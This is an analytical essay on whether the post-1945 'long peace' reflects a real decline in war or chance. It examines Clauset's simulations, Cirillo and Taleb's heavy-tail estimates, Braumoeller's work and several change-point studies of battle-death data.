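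Searching the whole record for quiet spells is right for someone who noticed the quiet first and looked for a cause afterwards. People who search a long record for patterns usually find one, so a fair test has to allow for the others they might have noticed. But the search is too lenient on the no-change hypothesis if the suspicion of a change had another source. Someone who expected nuclear weapons to prevent large wars would have predicted calm after 1945 in particular, and a quiet spell in the mid-nineteenth century would not have confirmed that prediction. CoW's shortage of nineteenth-century wars also favours the no-change hypothesis, because the simulation keeps the real starting dates and so can easily produce a quiet spell in that century.

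For someone with an independent reason to pick the 1940s as the dividing line, 0.10 seems the fairest of the three figures. But that line comes straight after the most violent stretch in the record, which makes the earlier period look as bad as possible and the later one calm by comparison. At the 1823–1913 rate, the expected number of large wars in 64 years is 6.3, and the chance of five or fewer is about 39%. By that standard, the years since 1940 look like a return to normal after an exceptional quarter-century. Someone who thinks the World Wars revealed the true danger of the modern system would reject that standard, and which view is right can't be decided from the counts alone.

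### How long would the peace have to last?

Clauset also ran his simulation forwards from 2003, with new wars beginning each year at the historical rate. He compared the simulated histories with a straight-line continuation of the long peace, in which a large war comes every 12.8 years, and looked for the year by which 95% of them had accumulated more large wars than the line. That takes about 100 years in Clauset's chapter, and 100 to 140 in the abstract of his 2018 paper. Since his data end in 2003, the long peace would have to continue until some time between about 2103 and 2143 to be distinguishable from an unchanged process. Even if no large war began after 2003, he finds, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

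This range depends on whether the comparison treats the rate before 1940 as known. If it does, the probability was already 0.054 in 2003, and one more year without a new large war would have brought it below 0.05. If it treats the rate as unknown, the period without a new large war would have had to last until 2014 for the probability to fall below 0.05.

The calculation can also include wars that began between 2004 and 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine is certainly large by Clauset's definition, and it appears to be the only war between states from those years that is. Adding it makes six large wars in 86 years. The probability of six or fewer is about 0.015 if the early rate is taken as known, and about 0.046, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, if the rate is treated as unknown.

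That result is fragile. One more large war beginning in 2026 would raise the probability back to about 0.075. At the 1823–1913 rate, the probability of six or fewer large wars in 86 years is about 0.26, which is no evidence of change. Anyone who repeats the test every few years and stops at the desired result also has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Still, it is hard to maintain that the counts will provide no useful evidence before the next century.

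Spagat and van Weezel have a different objection to the idea of a waiting period, which is that evidence builds up gradually. Suppose each war has a 2 in 362 chance of being at least as deadly as the First World War, relative to world population. The chance of 212 wars without one that deadly is 0.31. If the next 212 wars also passed without one, which would take about 60 or 70 years at the recent pace, the combined chance would be about 0.10. The evidence does not suddenly become stronger when this figure falls below 0.05. If another century of calm would be very strong evidence against the no-change hypothesis, then half a century should already be fairly strong evidence against it.

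They are also right that failing to reject a hypothesis is no reason to adopt it, because very different hypotheses can survive the same test. Their example is the hypothesis that wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. No war since then has come close to that size, so the data can't reject this hypothesis either. If it were true, the danger of such a war would have nearly disappeared, whereas under Clauset's stationary model that danger hasn't changed.

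### A stable record in a changing world

Clauset acknowledges that the small number of large wars weakens any test and is probably part of the reason his waiting time is so long. Adding civil wars would enlarge the sample, since they are about three times as common as wars between states, but he leaves them out because they have different causes and fewer of them grow very large. Spagat and van Weezel see no theoretical justification for separating them from interstate wars. Their larger sample makes a change easier to detect, but a change in the mix of civil and interstate wars could then look like a change in the danger of either.

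Clauset argues that the fit between the record and a stationary model limits the size of any change, so it "cannot have been a dramatic shift". He does not claim to have proved that nothing changed. But the limit is looser than his phrase suggests. Large wars went from one every 6.2 years in his first period to one every 12.8 in his second, and he counts this as compatible with no change. If the true rate had halved in 1940, the most likely record would look much like the real one, so the limit must allow the risk of large wars to have halved, which most people would call a dramatic change.

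In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, he describes himself as an optimist. He regards the absence of a large war on the European continent since 1945 as a clear success, and accepts that democracy, alliances and trade seem to reduce the risk of war. But he says their effect on the worldwide statistics is still too small to see. He thinks a richer model, with information about who was fighting and where, might make the effect detectable somewhat sooner.

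In the same interview, he discusses his estimate that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years if the rules of conflict stay constant. He uses the estimate to ask how far back the present rules could have applied, not to predict when such a war will happen. He reasons that if those rules had held through much of human history, such a war should probably have happened by now, and concludes that they must have changed at some time, but not in the past 200 years. A simpler explanation for the absence of such a war is that the world had fewer than a billion people before about 1800. But that also means the fitted curve can't describe earlier centuries, and extending it far into the future is no better justified.

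Clauset is puzzled most by the record's apparent stability. Since 1823 the number of states has grown nearly tenfold, and population, medicine, communications and weapons have changed enormously. He calls this stability "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation". In a passage quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), he accepts that people's choices shape particular wars and what happens in the shorter term, but thinks the international system is too spread out and changeable for individuals or coalitions to affect the long-run pattern as much. He also suggests that more war in some regions may have offset less war in others.

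The meaning of a flat record depends on the trend one expected. Clauset compares the record with a world in which the number of wars would have stayed the same if nobody had tried to prevent them. But if, as Richardson assumed, a growing population should bring more wars, the stability Clauset finds would be a sign that something has been holding war back.

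## Can a fall in war deaths be luck when a few wars cause most deaths?

Clauset's main test counts large wars, so one enormous death toll can't dominate the result. But people who say that war has declined often mean that fewer people die in it. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied the deaths themselves. They listed 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting civilians and including mass killing by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's. They concluded that the average of past wars understates the danger, and that the record gives no reason to think the danger has fallen. Their case for the first conclusion is much stronger than their case for the second.

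Deaths are spread extremely unevenly across conflicts. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later chapter by Cirillo and Taleb, gives a median of 40,000 deaths per conflict and an average of 1,067,568. Three-quarters of the conflicts killed fewer than 182,000 people. The Second World War killed 73 million, about 12% of all the deaths on the list.

### Why the average of past wars is usually too low

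Suppose that 999 wars in every 1,000 kill a million people and the remaining one kills a billion. The true average is just under two million deaths per war. A history of 300 wars has a 74% chance of including no billion-death war, in which case its average is one million, about half the true figure. The other 26% of histories include at least one such war, and their averages are 4.3 million or more. The errors cancel out over all possible histories, but we have only one history, and its average is probably too low.

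To estimate the missing part, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the larger wars and calculated the average from the curve. They used the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a war exceeds a threshold L by more than w deaths is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For very large wars, the distribution follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1 + 1/ξ. Their estimate of ξ, about 1.59, gives an exponent of 1.63, close to Clauset's 1.53. Both exponents are below 2, so the average death toll is infinite in theory, although the world's population limits how many people a war can kill.

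Cirillo and Taleb's solution was to stretch the scale of deaths so that the upper limit disappears. They first converted each death toll Y to the same share of the 2015 world population, H, which was 7.2 billion. They then applied a logarithmic transformation:

φ(Y) = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

With L at 145,000, this hardly changes an ordinary war. Ten million deaths become 10.007 million, and the Second World War goes from 228 million (its toll scaled up to the 2015 population) to 232 million. But a war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 to 5 billion, and one that killed 90% would go from 6.5 to 16.6 billion. As Y approaches the whole population, the transformed value grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb call it the "dual" variable. They could fit an unbounded curve to it and then convert back to real deaths, which gives a finite average:

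mean = L + (H − L) e^(ak) (ak)^a Γ(1 − a, ak), where a = 1/ξ and k = σ/H

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which a computer can evaluate. They call the result the shadow mean, because the data alone don't reveal it. For wars above various thresholds, it compares with the ordinary average as follows, with all figures scaled to the 2015 population:

| Wars above | Average of past wars | Shadow mean | Ratio |
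|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 deaths | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.9 |
| 145,000 deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.1 |
| 500,000 deaths | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 39.5 million | 65.5 million | 1.7 |

The exact ratios are not very reliable. For the last row the paper prints 1.85, but dividing its own two means gives 1.66. For the 145,000 threshold, the formula gives about 30 million with the published values of ξ and σ, not 36.9 million, which would lower the ratio to 1.7. Even so, if the curve is right, the true average is probably well above the observed one.

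That condition matters a great deal because most of the estimate comes from a part of the curve where there are no data. The conflict of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the third century, killed about 19% of humanity, the largest share of any on the list. On the fitted curve, wars that kill a larger share account for about 60% of the shadow mean.

### How bad can the old figures be?

Nobody knows how many people died in most of these conflicts. Estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion, which began in 755, range from 8 to 36 million. Part of the apparent loss may be people who survived but went uncounted, because the tax census had collapsed and fewer officials were left to count them. Cirillo and Taleb therefore generated 100,000 alternative histories, picking a random death toll between the lowest and highest estimates for each conflict. The tail exponent barely changed.

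They also generated 100,000 samples, randomly deleting up to a tenth of the larger conflicts each time. In more than 99% of these samples, ξ stayed above 1, so the theoretical average was still infinite. When they resampled the list with repeats, ξ was also above 1 in more than 99.5% of cases.

It is also hard to say where one conflict ends and the next begins. Pinker treats the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as a single event, while some historians divide them into between 12 and 55 conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb split long events into pieces of at most 25 years. They point out that a historian who grouped European wars as Pinker does the Mongol invasions could count everything from the Franco-Prussian War to 1945 as one event.

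These checks make a good case that the tail is heavy, although Spagat complained in 2017 that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data, so nobody else could repeat the checks. They are much less useful for judging whether the rate of war has changed. Random deletion is equally likely to remove a war from any century, whereas the wars missing from the record are mostly from the distant past. Of the 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500, which is about one a year, compared with one every 25 years before then. Nobody attributes that whole difference to war becoming more common.

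### Gaps between very large wars

Cirillo and Taleb's main argument about trends is that very large wars are so far apart that a few quiet decades mean little:

| Deaths of at least | Average gap, actual deaths | Average gap, deaths scaled to 2015 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

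One argument for luck is that sixty years without a conflict that killed five million people is short compared with the average gap of 93 years between such conflicts. But a LessWrong post, *No peace in our time?*, objects that this average is based on death counts that aren't adjusted for population, and includes centuries when the world had far fewer people. For most of the first millennium, five million deaths would have been more than 2% of humanity. The average gap over the whole period is therefore a poor guide to how often such wars should be expected in a modern world of billions.

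By the post's count, no conflict since 1945 has killed the equivalent of ten million people today, unless one accepts the highest estimate for the Korean War. The count evidently leaves out deaths under Mao, whose regime is on Cirillo and Taleb's list. If such conflicts follow a Poisson process with an average gap of 133 years, the probability of none in the seventy years to 2015 is 59%. With an average gap of 52 years, it is 26%. Luck remains a reasonable explanation in both cases, but the absence of such conflicts is more unusual than the 59% figure suggests.

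The gaps are also too uneven to fit a constant rate over the full 2,000 years. In a Poisson process, gaps typically differ from their average by about 74% of that average. For conflicts with at least five million deaths, the average gap is 93 years and the typical difference is 114 years, or 122%. The most likely reason is that early conflicts are missing from the data.

Cirillo and Taleb tested for a constant rate only in the data after 1500, where the records are better. The gaps between large conflicts had roughly the spread that a Poisson process predicts, and the length of one gap did not help predict the next. They also couldn't reject the hypothesis that conflicts were equally likely in every part of the period. A graph in their later chapter shows the number of recorded conflicts "clearly increasing" since 1500, which they attribute, probably rightly, to better reporting. But better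 reporting can also hide a real decline. If the share of wars that historians record doubled while the true rate halved, the count would stay level.

### Pinker and Spagat's reply

Spagat wrote a column in *Significance* on the chances of a third world war, and Cirillo and Taleb (2016) responded to it in *What are the chances of war?* Spagat and Pinker then objected in *Warfare*, a letter published that June, that Cirillo and Taleb were attacking a book they showed no sign of having read.

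Pinker's book discusses heavy tails. By his count, its chapter on major war begins with 21 pages on how historians over-interpret trends, followed by a dozen on the distribution of war sizes. He also denies claiming that the mean of war deaths changed, since he had noted that a power law may not have a calculable mean. He describes wars between great powers as growing steadily more destructive from 1500 until 1945. He claims that something changed in 1945 and could change back. He never claimed a steady decline over two millennia, so searching for one does not test his argument.

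Spagat and Pinker explain the disagreement with an urn full of numbered balls. They accept that drawing several low numbers in a row doesn't show that the urn has no high ones. But they want to know whether the urn's contents have changed since 1945. Answering that requires comparing the draws before that date with the draws after it, which Cirillo and Taleb's paper doesn't do.

A test of a long record can miss a recent change. In an example from Spagat's 2017 talk, a fair coin lands on heads 250 times in 500 tosses. Someone then bends it, and it lands on heads 35 times in the next 50. That makes 285 heads in 550 tosses, and a fair coin gives a result at least that far from half about four times in ten, so a test of the whole sequence finds nothing. But a fair coin gives a result at least as lopsided as 35 out of 50 less than 1% of the time, so a test of the last 50 tosses alone detects the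 change. In the same way, a test of two thousand years of war could miss a change after 1945.

Comparing the two periods may not give an answer, because there are so few huge wars. Spagat made this point himself in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). Suppose that in 1945 the world went from one huge war every 100 years to one every 500. He estimates that it would take hundreds of years to detect the change from the dates and sizes of wars alone. This fivefold fall would less than double the probability of 81 years without a huge war, from 44% to 85%.

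### Taleb's test of the years since 1945

Taleb tested the period after 1945 in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*. He started from the Second World War, drew about 200 later conflicts at random from an unchanging heavy-tailed distribution, and fitted a straight line through their death tolls. He repeated this 100,000 times. The simulation allows for the downward slope that starting from such a peak tends to produce.

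In the real data, the line fell by about 156,000 deaths per conflict. The simulated slopes averaged −28,000, with a standard deviation of 404,000, so the real slope was only about 0.3 standard deviations below the average. Scientists usually want a difference of about two. Taleb concluded that the apparent decline is noise.

But this test couldn't have detected even the complete end of war deaths. If the Second World War had been followed by 205 conflicts that killed nobody, the fitted line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, almost exactly the average in the simulations. The simulated slopes vary so much because one enormous war near either end of the sequence can tilt the line steeply. Taleb's result shows that fitting a straight line to death tolls can't reliably detect a decline, so the result gives almost no information about whether one took place.

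Cirillo and Taleb could accept this and say it supports their broader point. In their chapter they write that the data favour neither change nor stability: "Very simply: we cannot say." That is a fair reading of their evidence. But a few pages later they write that humanity "seems to be as belligerent as always". This is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow, because data that can't reveal a fall in the danger also can't show that the danger stayed the same.

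Their case for caution is better. They quote the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was clearly declining and that Europe had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. The following century was the most murderous in history. They also argue that, with heavy tails, a long quiet spell can't rule out enormous wars, though a single one shows they are possible. They think it makes no sense to say that violence has fallen if the risk of extreme wars may not have, since those wars make up most of the average.

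This last argument depends on what "violence" means. If it means the expected number of deaths, the argument is correct, and nobody can show that violence has fallen without knowing about the largest wars. If it means how often countries go to war, the rare, very large wars hardly affect it. A forecaster can therefore have good evidence about the frequency of wars and almost none about expected deaths.

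### Braumoeller's two questions

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller asks first how readily states start fighting and then how deadly the fighting becomes. He measures the first by counting uses of force between states, which separates the decision to fight from the luck that affects what follows. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, an interview about an earlier paper, he explained that a government that uses force is rolling the dice, because it can't know how large the conflict will become.

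Braumoeller divides this count by the opportunities to fight, which leaves out pairs like Bolivia and Botswana. In the earlier paper, he measured opportunity in two ways. The stricter one counts only pairs of states that share a border or have no more than 150 miles of sea between them. The other gives every pair a score based on the distance between the two states and the power of the stronger one. On this second measure, the United States has opportunities to fight in much of the world, while Chile has very few. When empires broke up into many small, weak states, the number of countries rose, but the opportunity for countries to fight each other fell on the same measure.

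Relative to these opportunities, Braumoeller finds periods of more and less conflict but no steady decline since 1816. The rate was low in the decades after the Napoleonic Wars and fell again after the Cold War. He attributes the calmer periods to international orders, such as the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their disputes after 1815. In a review of the book, Spagat calls this part of the argument rather convincing. It doesn't contradict Pinker, who also describes an uneven and reversible decline.

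Braumoeller told Popular Science that about 150 years would have to pass without another very large war before we could be confident that anything had changed. He put the historical average at one or two such wars a century. At an unchanged rate of two a century, the chance of none in 150 years is 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. At one a century, the chance is 22%, and it would take 300 years to reach 5%.

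Braumoeller tested whether wars had become less deadly by fitting power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and comparing their slopes. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, he measured size by total deaths, deaths relative to world population and deaths relative to the populations of the countries fighting. None of the three measures gave good evidence of a decline. He concluded that the danger remains, and based his warning that "We're all going to die" on projecting his power laws far beyond the largest war on record.

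Spagat calls the case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes weak and confused. Braumoeller couldn't reject the hypothesis that the two slopes were equal, and then treated the two distributions as identical. But failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it's true, and the slope is only one feature of a distribution. If every war after 1945 had killed a tenth as many people as it would have before, the slope of the power law would be the same, because it describes only how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

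This also explains how Braumoeller and Miles Williams can both be right, though Braumoeller found no change in deaths relative to population and Williams, comparing the logarithms of deaths, found a clear fall. Williams measured the size of a typical war, while Braumoeller measured how quickly the largest wars become rarer as their size increases.

### Power law or lognormal?

All these arguments from heavy tails assume that war sizes follow something like a power law. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls form a bell curve. A lognormal can also produce a few enormous wars among many small ones, but each tenfold increase in size reduces the chance of a war at least that large by a bigger factor than the one before, whereas in a power law the factor stays the same. The average of a lognormal is also always finite.

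In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) describe the sizes of whole wars as an approximate power law, with exponents between about 1.5 and 1.7 in several studies, including Clauset's and Braumoeller's. In a 2024 working paper, Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel argue instead that a lognormal makes more sense. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) prefer the inverse Burr, a distribution from actuarial science. It departs from a power law among the smaller wars but approaches one among the largest, so the problem of the heavy tail would remain.

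The 2019 paper also suggests how the approximate power law might arise. Death tolls from attacks and battles within a single war also follow a power law, but with an exponent of about 2.5, which gives a much thinner tail. The researchers simulated 1,000 wars, giving each its own exponent, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a number of events drawn from a lognormal distribution. They then added up the deaths in each war. Samples of 100 wars typically produced exponents between 1.5 and 1.7, much like the real record.

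The biggest simulated wars combined many events with an unusually high share of large ones. With these settings, about one war in six has an exponent below 2, which means a few enormous events make up most of the total. A single power law fit the sizes of the simulated wars well, even though no single power law generated them. A good fit to real wars, such as Clauset's p value of 0.78, is therefore weak evidence that the same power law holds for wars larger than any on record.

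Cirillo and Taleb's list shows how much depends on the choice. The table below compares their fitted curve for actual deaths with a rough lognormal that has the same median and upper quartile as the list:

| Conflicts that kill more than | Share under their power-law fit | Share under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 73 million (the Second World War) | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.0003% |

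The power law and lognormal curves differ by a factor of about three at ten million deaths and nearly 300 at a billion. Judging by the average gap of 133 years, about 2.5% of the conflicts on the list killed at least ten million people, so the power law fits better at that size. A lognormal fitted only to the larger conflicts would come closer to that figure, and there are too few large conflicts to tell which curve is better.

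Researchers can use ordinary statistical tests on the logarithms of deaths if war sizes follow a lognormal distribution, as Williams argues, but also if they follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53. Under that power law, the logarithms still have a finite average and a finite spread, even though the deaths themselves do not. However, these tests compare typical wars, and the dispute over luck is mostly about the largest ones.

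A thinner tail would also leave luck at least as good an explanation for the absence of enormous wars since 1945, because such wars would be so rare that long gaps between them would be normal. But it would make the World Wars harder to explain as luck. Under the rough lognormal, a list of 565 conflicts has only about a one in five chance of including any as deadly as the Second World War, whereas the power law predicts about three. Someone who prefers the lognormal therefore has more reason to think that the early twentieth century was exceptionally dangerous, and that the underlying odds of huge wars changed at least once.

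## Do methods that search for a turning point find one?

Several groups of researchers have estimated the date of any change from the data instead of fixing it at the end of the Second World War. Most found a turning point in or near 1950. Clauset's simulations showed that an unchanging process could easily produce the same record, so the results seem to conflict.

### How a search works

In a change-point analysis, the researcher puts the wars in order of date, cuts the series into pieces and fits a separate model to each piece. Each piece has a cost, which is low if the model describes its wars well. More cuts always improve the fit, and with no penalty for them the best solution would put every war in a piece of its own. The researcher therefore looks for the number of cuts, m, and the positions that minimise

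cost(piece 1) + cost(piece 2) + … + cost(piece m + 1) + f(m)

where f(m) is a penalty that grows with the number of cuts.

An early analysis by the statistician Nils Lid Hjort, in the 2018 University of Oslo commentary, shows how much the result depends on the penalty. Hjort took the 51 CoW wars above 7,061 battle deaths, assumed a power law and looked for the best single cut. That cut fell at the second phase of the Vietnam War, which CoW dates from 7 February 1965. The tail exponent was 1.45 for the 37 wars before the cut and 1.93 for the 14 after it. With those exponents, the chance that a war of 7,061 deaths would grow at least tenfold fell from 35% to 12%.

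The usual measure of misfit is minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed sizes under the fitted model. Hjort's cut lowers this measure by about 4.7 but adds two parameters, a second exponent and the date of the cut. Akaike's information criterion, a common penalty, adds 2 for each extra parameter, or 4 in all, so the cut slightly improves the score. The stricter Bayesian information criterion adds the logarithm of the number of wars, about 3.9, for each extra parameter, or about 7.9 in all, so the cut worsens the score.

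### Why a date chosen from the data needs a stricter test

If a researcher tests twenty unrelated dates in a series that never changed, using the conventional 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. In a real series, tests at neighbouring dates compare nearly the same groups of wars, so a search is less misleading than twenty separate tests, but its false alarm rate is still far above 5%.

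The test therefore has to be stricter when the date comes from a search. If someone names a date in advance, a test statistic of 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. If the researcher picks the best date from the middle 70% of a long series, the statistic has to be nearly 9. Hjort's 4.7 would have been significant if someone had predicted a change in 1965, but it is too small for a date found by searching.

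Hjort's own checks support the same conclusion. He first compared the wars before and after the cut as if he had known the date beforehand, and reported a p value of 0.007. (His averages imply about 0.02, and the lower figure seems to come from entering the two group sizes in the wrong order.) He then tested for a change at any date. A general test gave a p value of roughly 0.46 by the usual approximation, which is far from rejecting the hypothesis of no change. A second test, which he weighted to detect this kind of change, gave 0.06.

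A search also tends to place the boundary right after a very large war, because that maximizes the difference between the two periods. The last war in Hjort's earlier group is Vietnam, for which CoW records about a million battle deaths. Moving it into the later group would lower that group's exponent from 1.93 to about 1.75.

Even a date fixed beforehand, such as 1945, is independent of the data only if the reason for choosing it is.

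### The Norwegian estimate of 1950

In the final version of this work, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 wars, not just the largest 51. Hjort (2022), in *The CAS Year*, a set of lecture slides, gives the model, here with one letter changed:

P(a war kills at most z) = [y / (1 + y)]^κ, where y = ((z − 1,000)/μ)^θ

Here μ sets the scale, and κ and θ set the shape. For very large wars the curve approaches a power law with a tail exponent of θ + 1. The model uses data from the smaller wars, and its results don't depend on a cut-off such as 7,061. Switching to this model moved the best estimate of the date from 1965 to 1950.

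That date is very uncertain. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers simulate many records for each possible date, with the change happening then, and check whether the real record looks typical of them. The dates that pass form a confidence set. In the plot on Hjort's slides, the sets at the highest confidence levels cover nearly the whole record. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

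The method also assumes exactly one change, and a sudden one. It will produce a date even if nothing changed, as Cunen (2018) explains in *Wars and Whales*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier draft of the paper. Cunen therefore recommends also estimating the size of the change, and says the team should perhaps have tested for a change before searching for its date.

The researchers measured the change by the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed. Cunen reports that it was significantly lower after 1950 than before. Hjort's slides give a p value of 0.022 for this change and report no significant change in the median. This suggests that fewer wars grew large, though the typical war may not have changed much.

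Nygård told Apollon that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it. He probably meant the upper quartile, since other measures give different ratios. The Oslo commentary allows two comparisons, though neither divides the wars at 1950. The figures for the 51 largest wars below follow from Hjort's two exponents:

| Wars compared | Measure | Battle deaths before | Battle deaths after |
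|---|---|---|---|
| All 95, divided at 1945 | Median | 11,808 | 5,330 |
| The 51 largest, divided at 1965 | Median | about 33,000 | about 15,000 |
| The 51 largest, divided at 1965 | Upper quartile | about 153,000 | about 32,000 |

Cunen told Apollon that we can already say the world has become more peaceful. The thesis gives a more cautious description, presenting the result as a way of generating hypotheses and acknowledging "appreciable uncertainty" in the conclusions. The cautious description is better because the study began by assuming a change.

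### A search that allows several breaks

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed any number of breaks, including none. They used all the types of war in CoW, including civil wars, and repeated the analysis on Kristian Gleditsch's longer list. They chose no dates in advance, to avoid imposing a modern view of which moments were turning points.

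The researchers first tested the available methods on artificial records. Each record had 600 wars, and the tail exponent changed from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through, so a good method should have reported one break near the middle. Most of the standard methods failed. One of the worst regularly reported more than fifty breaks, limited only by the maximum the researchers had set. Many of these methods look for changes in the mean or the variance, and in heavy-tailed data a single enormous war can change both.

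The most successful method compares the whole distribution of sizes in different pieces, with extra weight on the largest, and doesn't assume any particular formula for it. It still needs a penalty, and the researchers found that no single penalty was reliable:

- CROPS tries a whole range of penalties and looks for the point at which further breaks stop improving the fit by much. It was usually the more accurate of the two when there was a real break. When there was none, it reported three or more in about 64% of trials.
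- mBIC is a modified form of the Bayesian information criterion. When there was no break, it correctly reported none in about 55% of trials, so it gave a false alarm in the other 45%.

Fagan and colleagues therefore accept a break only if both penalties produce it. If mBIC gives no breaks and CROPS gives more than two, they conclude that nothing changed. They treat any other break as a candidate that needs interpretation. Requiring agreement is safer than relying on either penalty alone, but the two results are not independent, since a chance run of large wars could produce a false break under both.

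Even the best method was imprecise about dates. In the artificial records, only about a third of the breaks it reported were within eight wars of the true one, which corresponds to roughly three years of real history. The results for the real wars were:

| Data | Total battle deaths | Deaths relative to world population |
|---|---|---|
| CoW, all types of war | Breaks at 1913 and 1946 | Candidates at 1883, 1912, the 1950s and 1994 |
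| Gleditsch's list | Candidates in the 1840s, before the First World War, in the mid-1930s, after the Second and at 1994 | Break at 1994, with other candidates |

They then pooled the breaks from every version of the data and found clusters between 1910 and 1950, in the 1830s and around 1994. They treat 1910 and 1950 as the approximate start and end of a "great violence". The 1990s break is the most consistent of the less certain ones, but it depends partly on dividing deaths by population. They also found a possible break in the 1930s, which might reflect the civil and proxy wars of that decade.

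As a check, the researchers looked for a series without breaks and found one in CoW's non-state wars, which are fought between groups that are not states. mBIC gave no breaks and CROPS gave many close together, as in the artificial records where nothing changed. The method therefore doesn't find a turning point in every series. But these wars are only a small part of the data and none was enormous, so the method could have missed a real change among them.

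The search also cannot detect changes in how often wars begin. In the 2019 preprint, Fagan and colleagues use the starting dates only to put the wars in order. If every gap between wars had doubled after 1950 while the sizes stayed the same, their results would not change. Detecting a fall in frequency requires a separate test, such as those researchers have run on Project Mars.

The University of York's press release, *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), overstated the paper's findings. The paper isn't meant to prove or disprove a thesis about peace, and it tests for sudden changes but not gradual ones. Its support for the long peace is indirect, because it shows that the years after 1950 differ from the violent decades just before them, but not that they differ from the nineteenth century.

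### Results that depend on population

Spagat and van Weezel tested only 1945 and 1950 rather than searching for a date. They did their calculation for the three deadliest wars relative to world population, then repeated it for every other war size on Gleditsch's list. Each p value is the probability of seeing so few wars that large after the date if their share of all wars had stayed the same as before it.

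No p value fell below 0.05 with the boundary at 1945, but many did with the boundary at 1950, and some fell below 0.01. The results differ because two huge wars, the second phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, began in those five years. The later boundary puts both in the earlier period, which then contains all eight of the deadliest wars relative to population. The p values rise again, to about 0.5, at the sizes of the Vietnam War, the Iran-Iraq War and the war in southern Sudan.

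This is a small example of the problem of choosing a date after seeing the data. Spagat and van Weezel acknowledge that moving the boundary forward strengthens their case, but they don't raise the threshold to account for trying two dates and many sizes. Including civil wars also makes a difference, and they attribute this to the larger sample. Most importantly, they found no similar result without dividing by population, and they point out that the risk of death per person could have changed while the process behind total deaths stayed the same.

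van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used almost the same data to estimate the probability of a decline directly. For each year from 1859 to 1970, he estimated the share of wars above a given size from the wars up to that year, then added the later wars and estimated it again. The probability of decline is how often the updated share is lower than the original one in 10,000 random draws. He averaged this over several sizes.

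For deaths relative to population, the probability of a decline was highest for a change in 1947. For every possible date from 1940 onwards, it was at least 0.66, which climate scientists call "likely" in their guidelines. For most sizes, the share of wars that large after 1946 was about half the share predicted from the earlier record. For total deaths, the probability of a decline was never above 0.37.

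Both figures are probably too cautious. The updated share covers both periods, so the method compares the earlier period with the whole record instead of with the later period. With three huge wars among 362 before the boundary and none among 212 after it, his method gives a 70% probability of decline. A direct comparison of the two periods gives about 84%, assuming all rates were equally plausible to begin with. The average for total deaths also includes a zero for the threshold of 1,000 deaths, which every war on the list meets by definition. Leaving out that zero would raise the peak from 0.37 to about 0.42, which is still no evidence of a decline.

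So these two studies mostly support a decline in the average person's risk of dying in war, and they show only that war deaths did not grow as fast as the population.

### Why the searches and the simulations disagree

Clauset and the Norwegian researchers disagree partly because they started from different assumptions. Clauset assumed that nothing had changed and tested whether the record was unusual enough to reject that assumption, while the Norwegian researchers assumed that something had changed and looked for the date. If the evidence for a change is moderate, both methods can work as intended and still give different results, because the simulations fail to reject the no-change hypothesis and the search still produces a best date.

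They also allow for chance differently. Clauset's 62% is the probability of a spell as quiet as the long peace occurring somewhere in the record. A comparison of the wars before and after 1950 doesn't adjust for how the date was chosen, even though the search selected 1950 because of the contrast between the two periods.

The biggest difference, though, may be whether one counts by years or by wars. In CoW, 60 wars began up to and including 1950, and 20 of them were large by Clauset's definition of at least 26,625 battle deaths. Of the 35 that began later, four were large. Those are the same wars in both rows below:

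| Comparison, with the boundary after 1950 | Earlier period | Later period | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large wars per year | 20 in 128 years | 4 in 53 years | 0.13 |
| Large wars as a share of all wars | 20 of 60 (33%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.02 |

The share fell by about two-thirds, but wars of all sizes began more often after 1950, so the yearly rate of large wars only halved. A change-point analysis of war sizes detects the fall in the share. A forecaster who wants to know the chance of a large war in the next decade needs the yearly rate, for which the evidence is much weaker. (Neither probability allows for the search that produced the date.)

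The share may appear to fall partly because CoW is missing some nineteenth-century wars. Judging by the Mars list, few of those wars were very large, so adding them would lower the earlier share and bring it closer to the later one.

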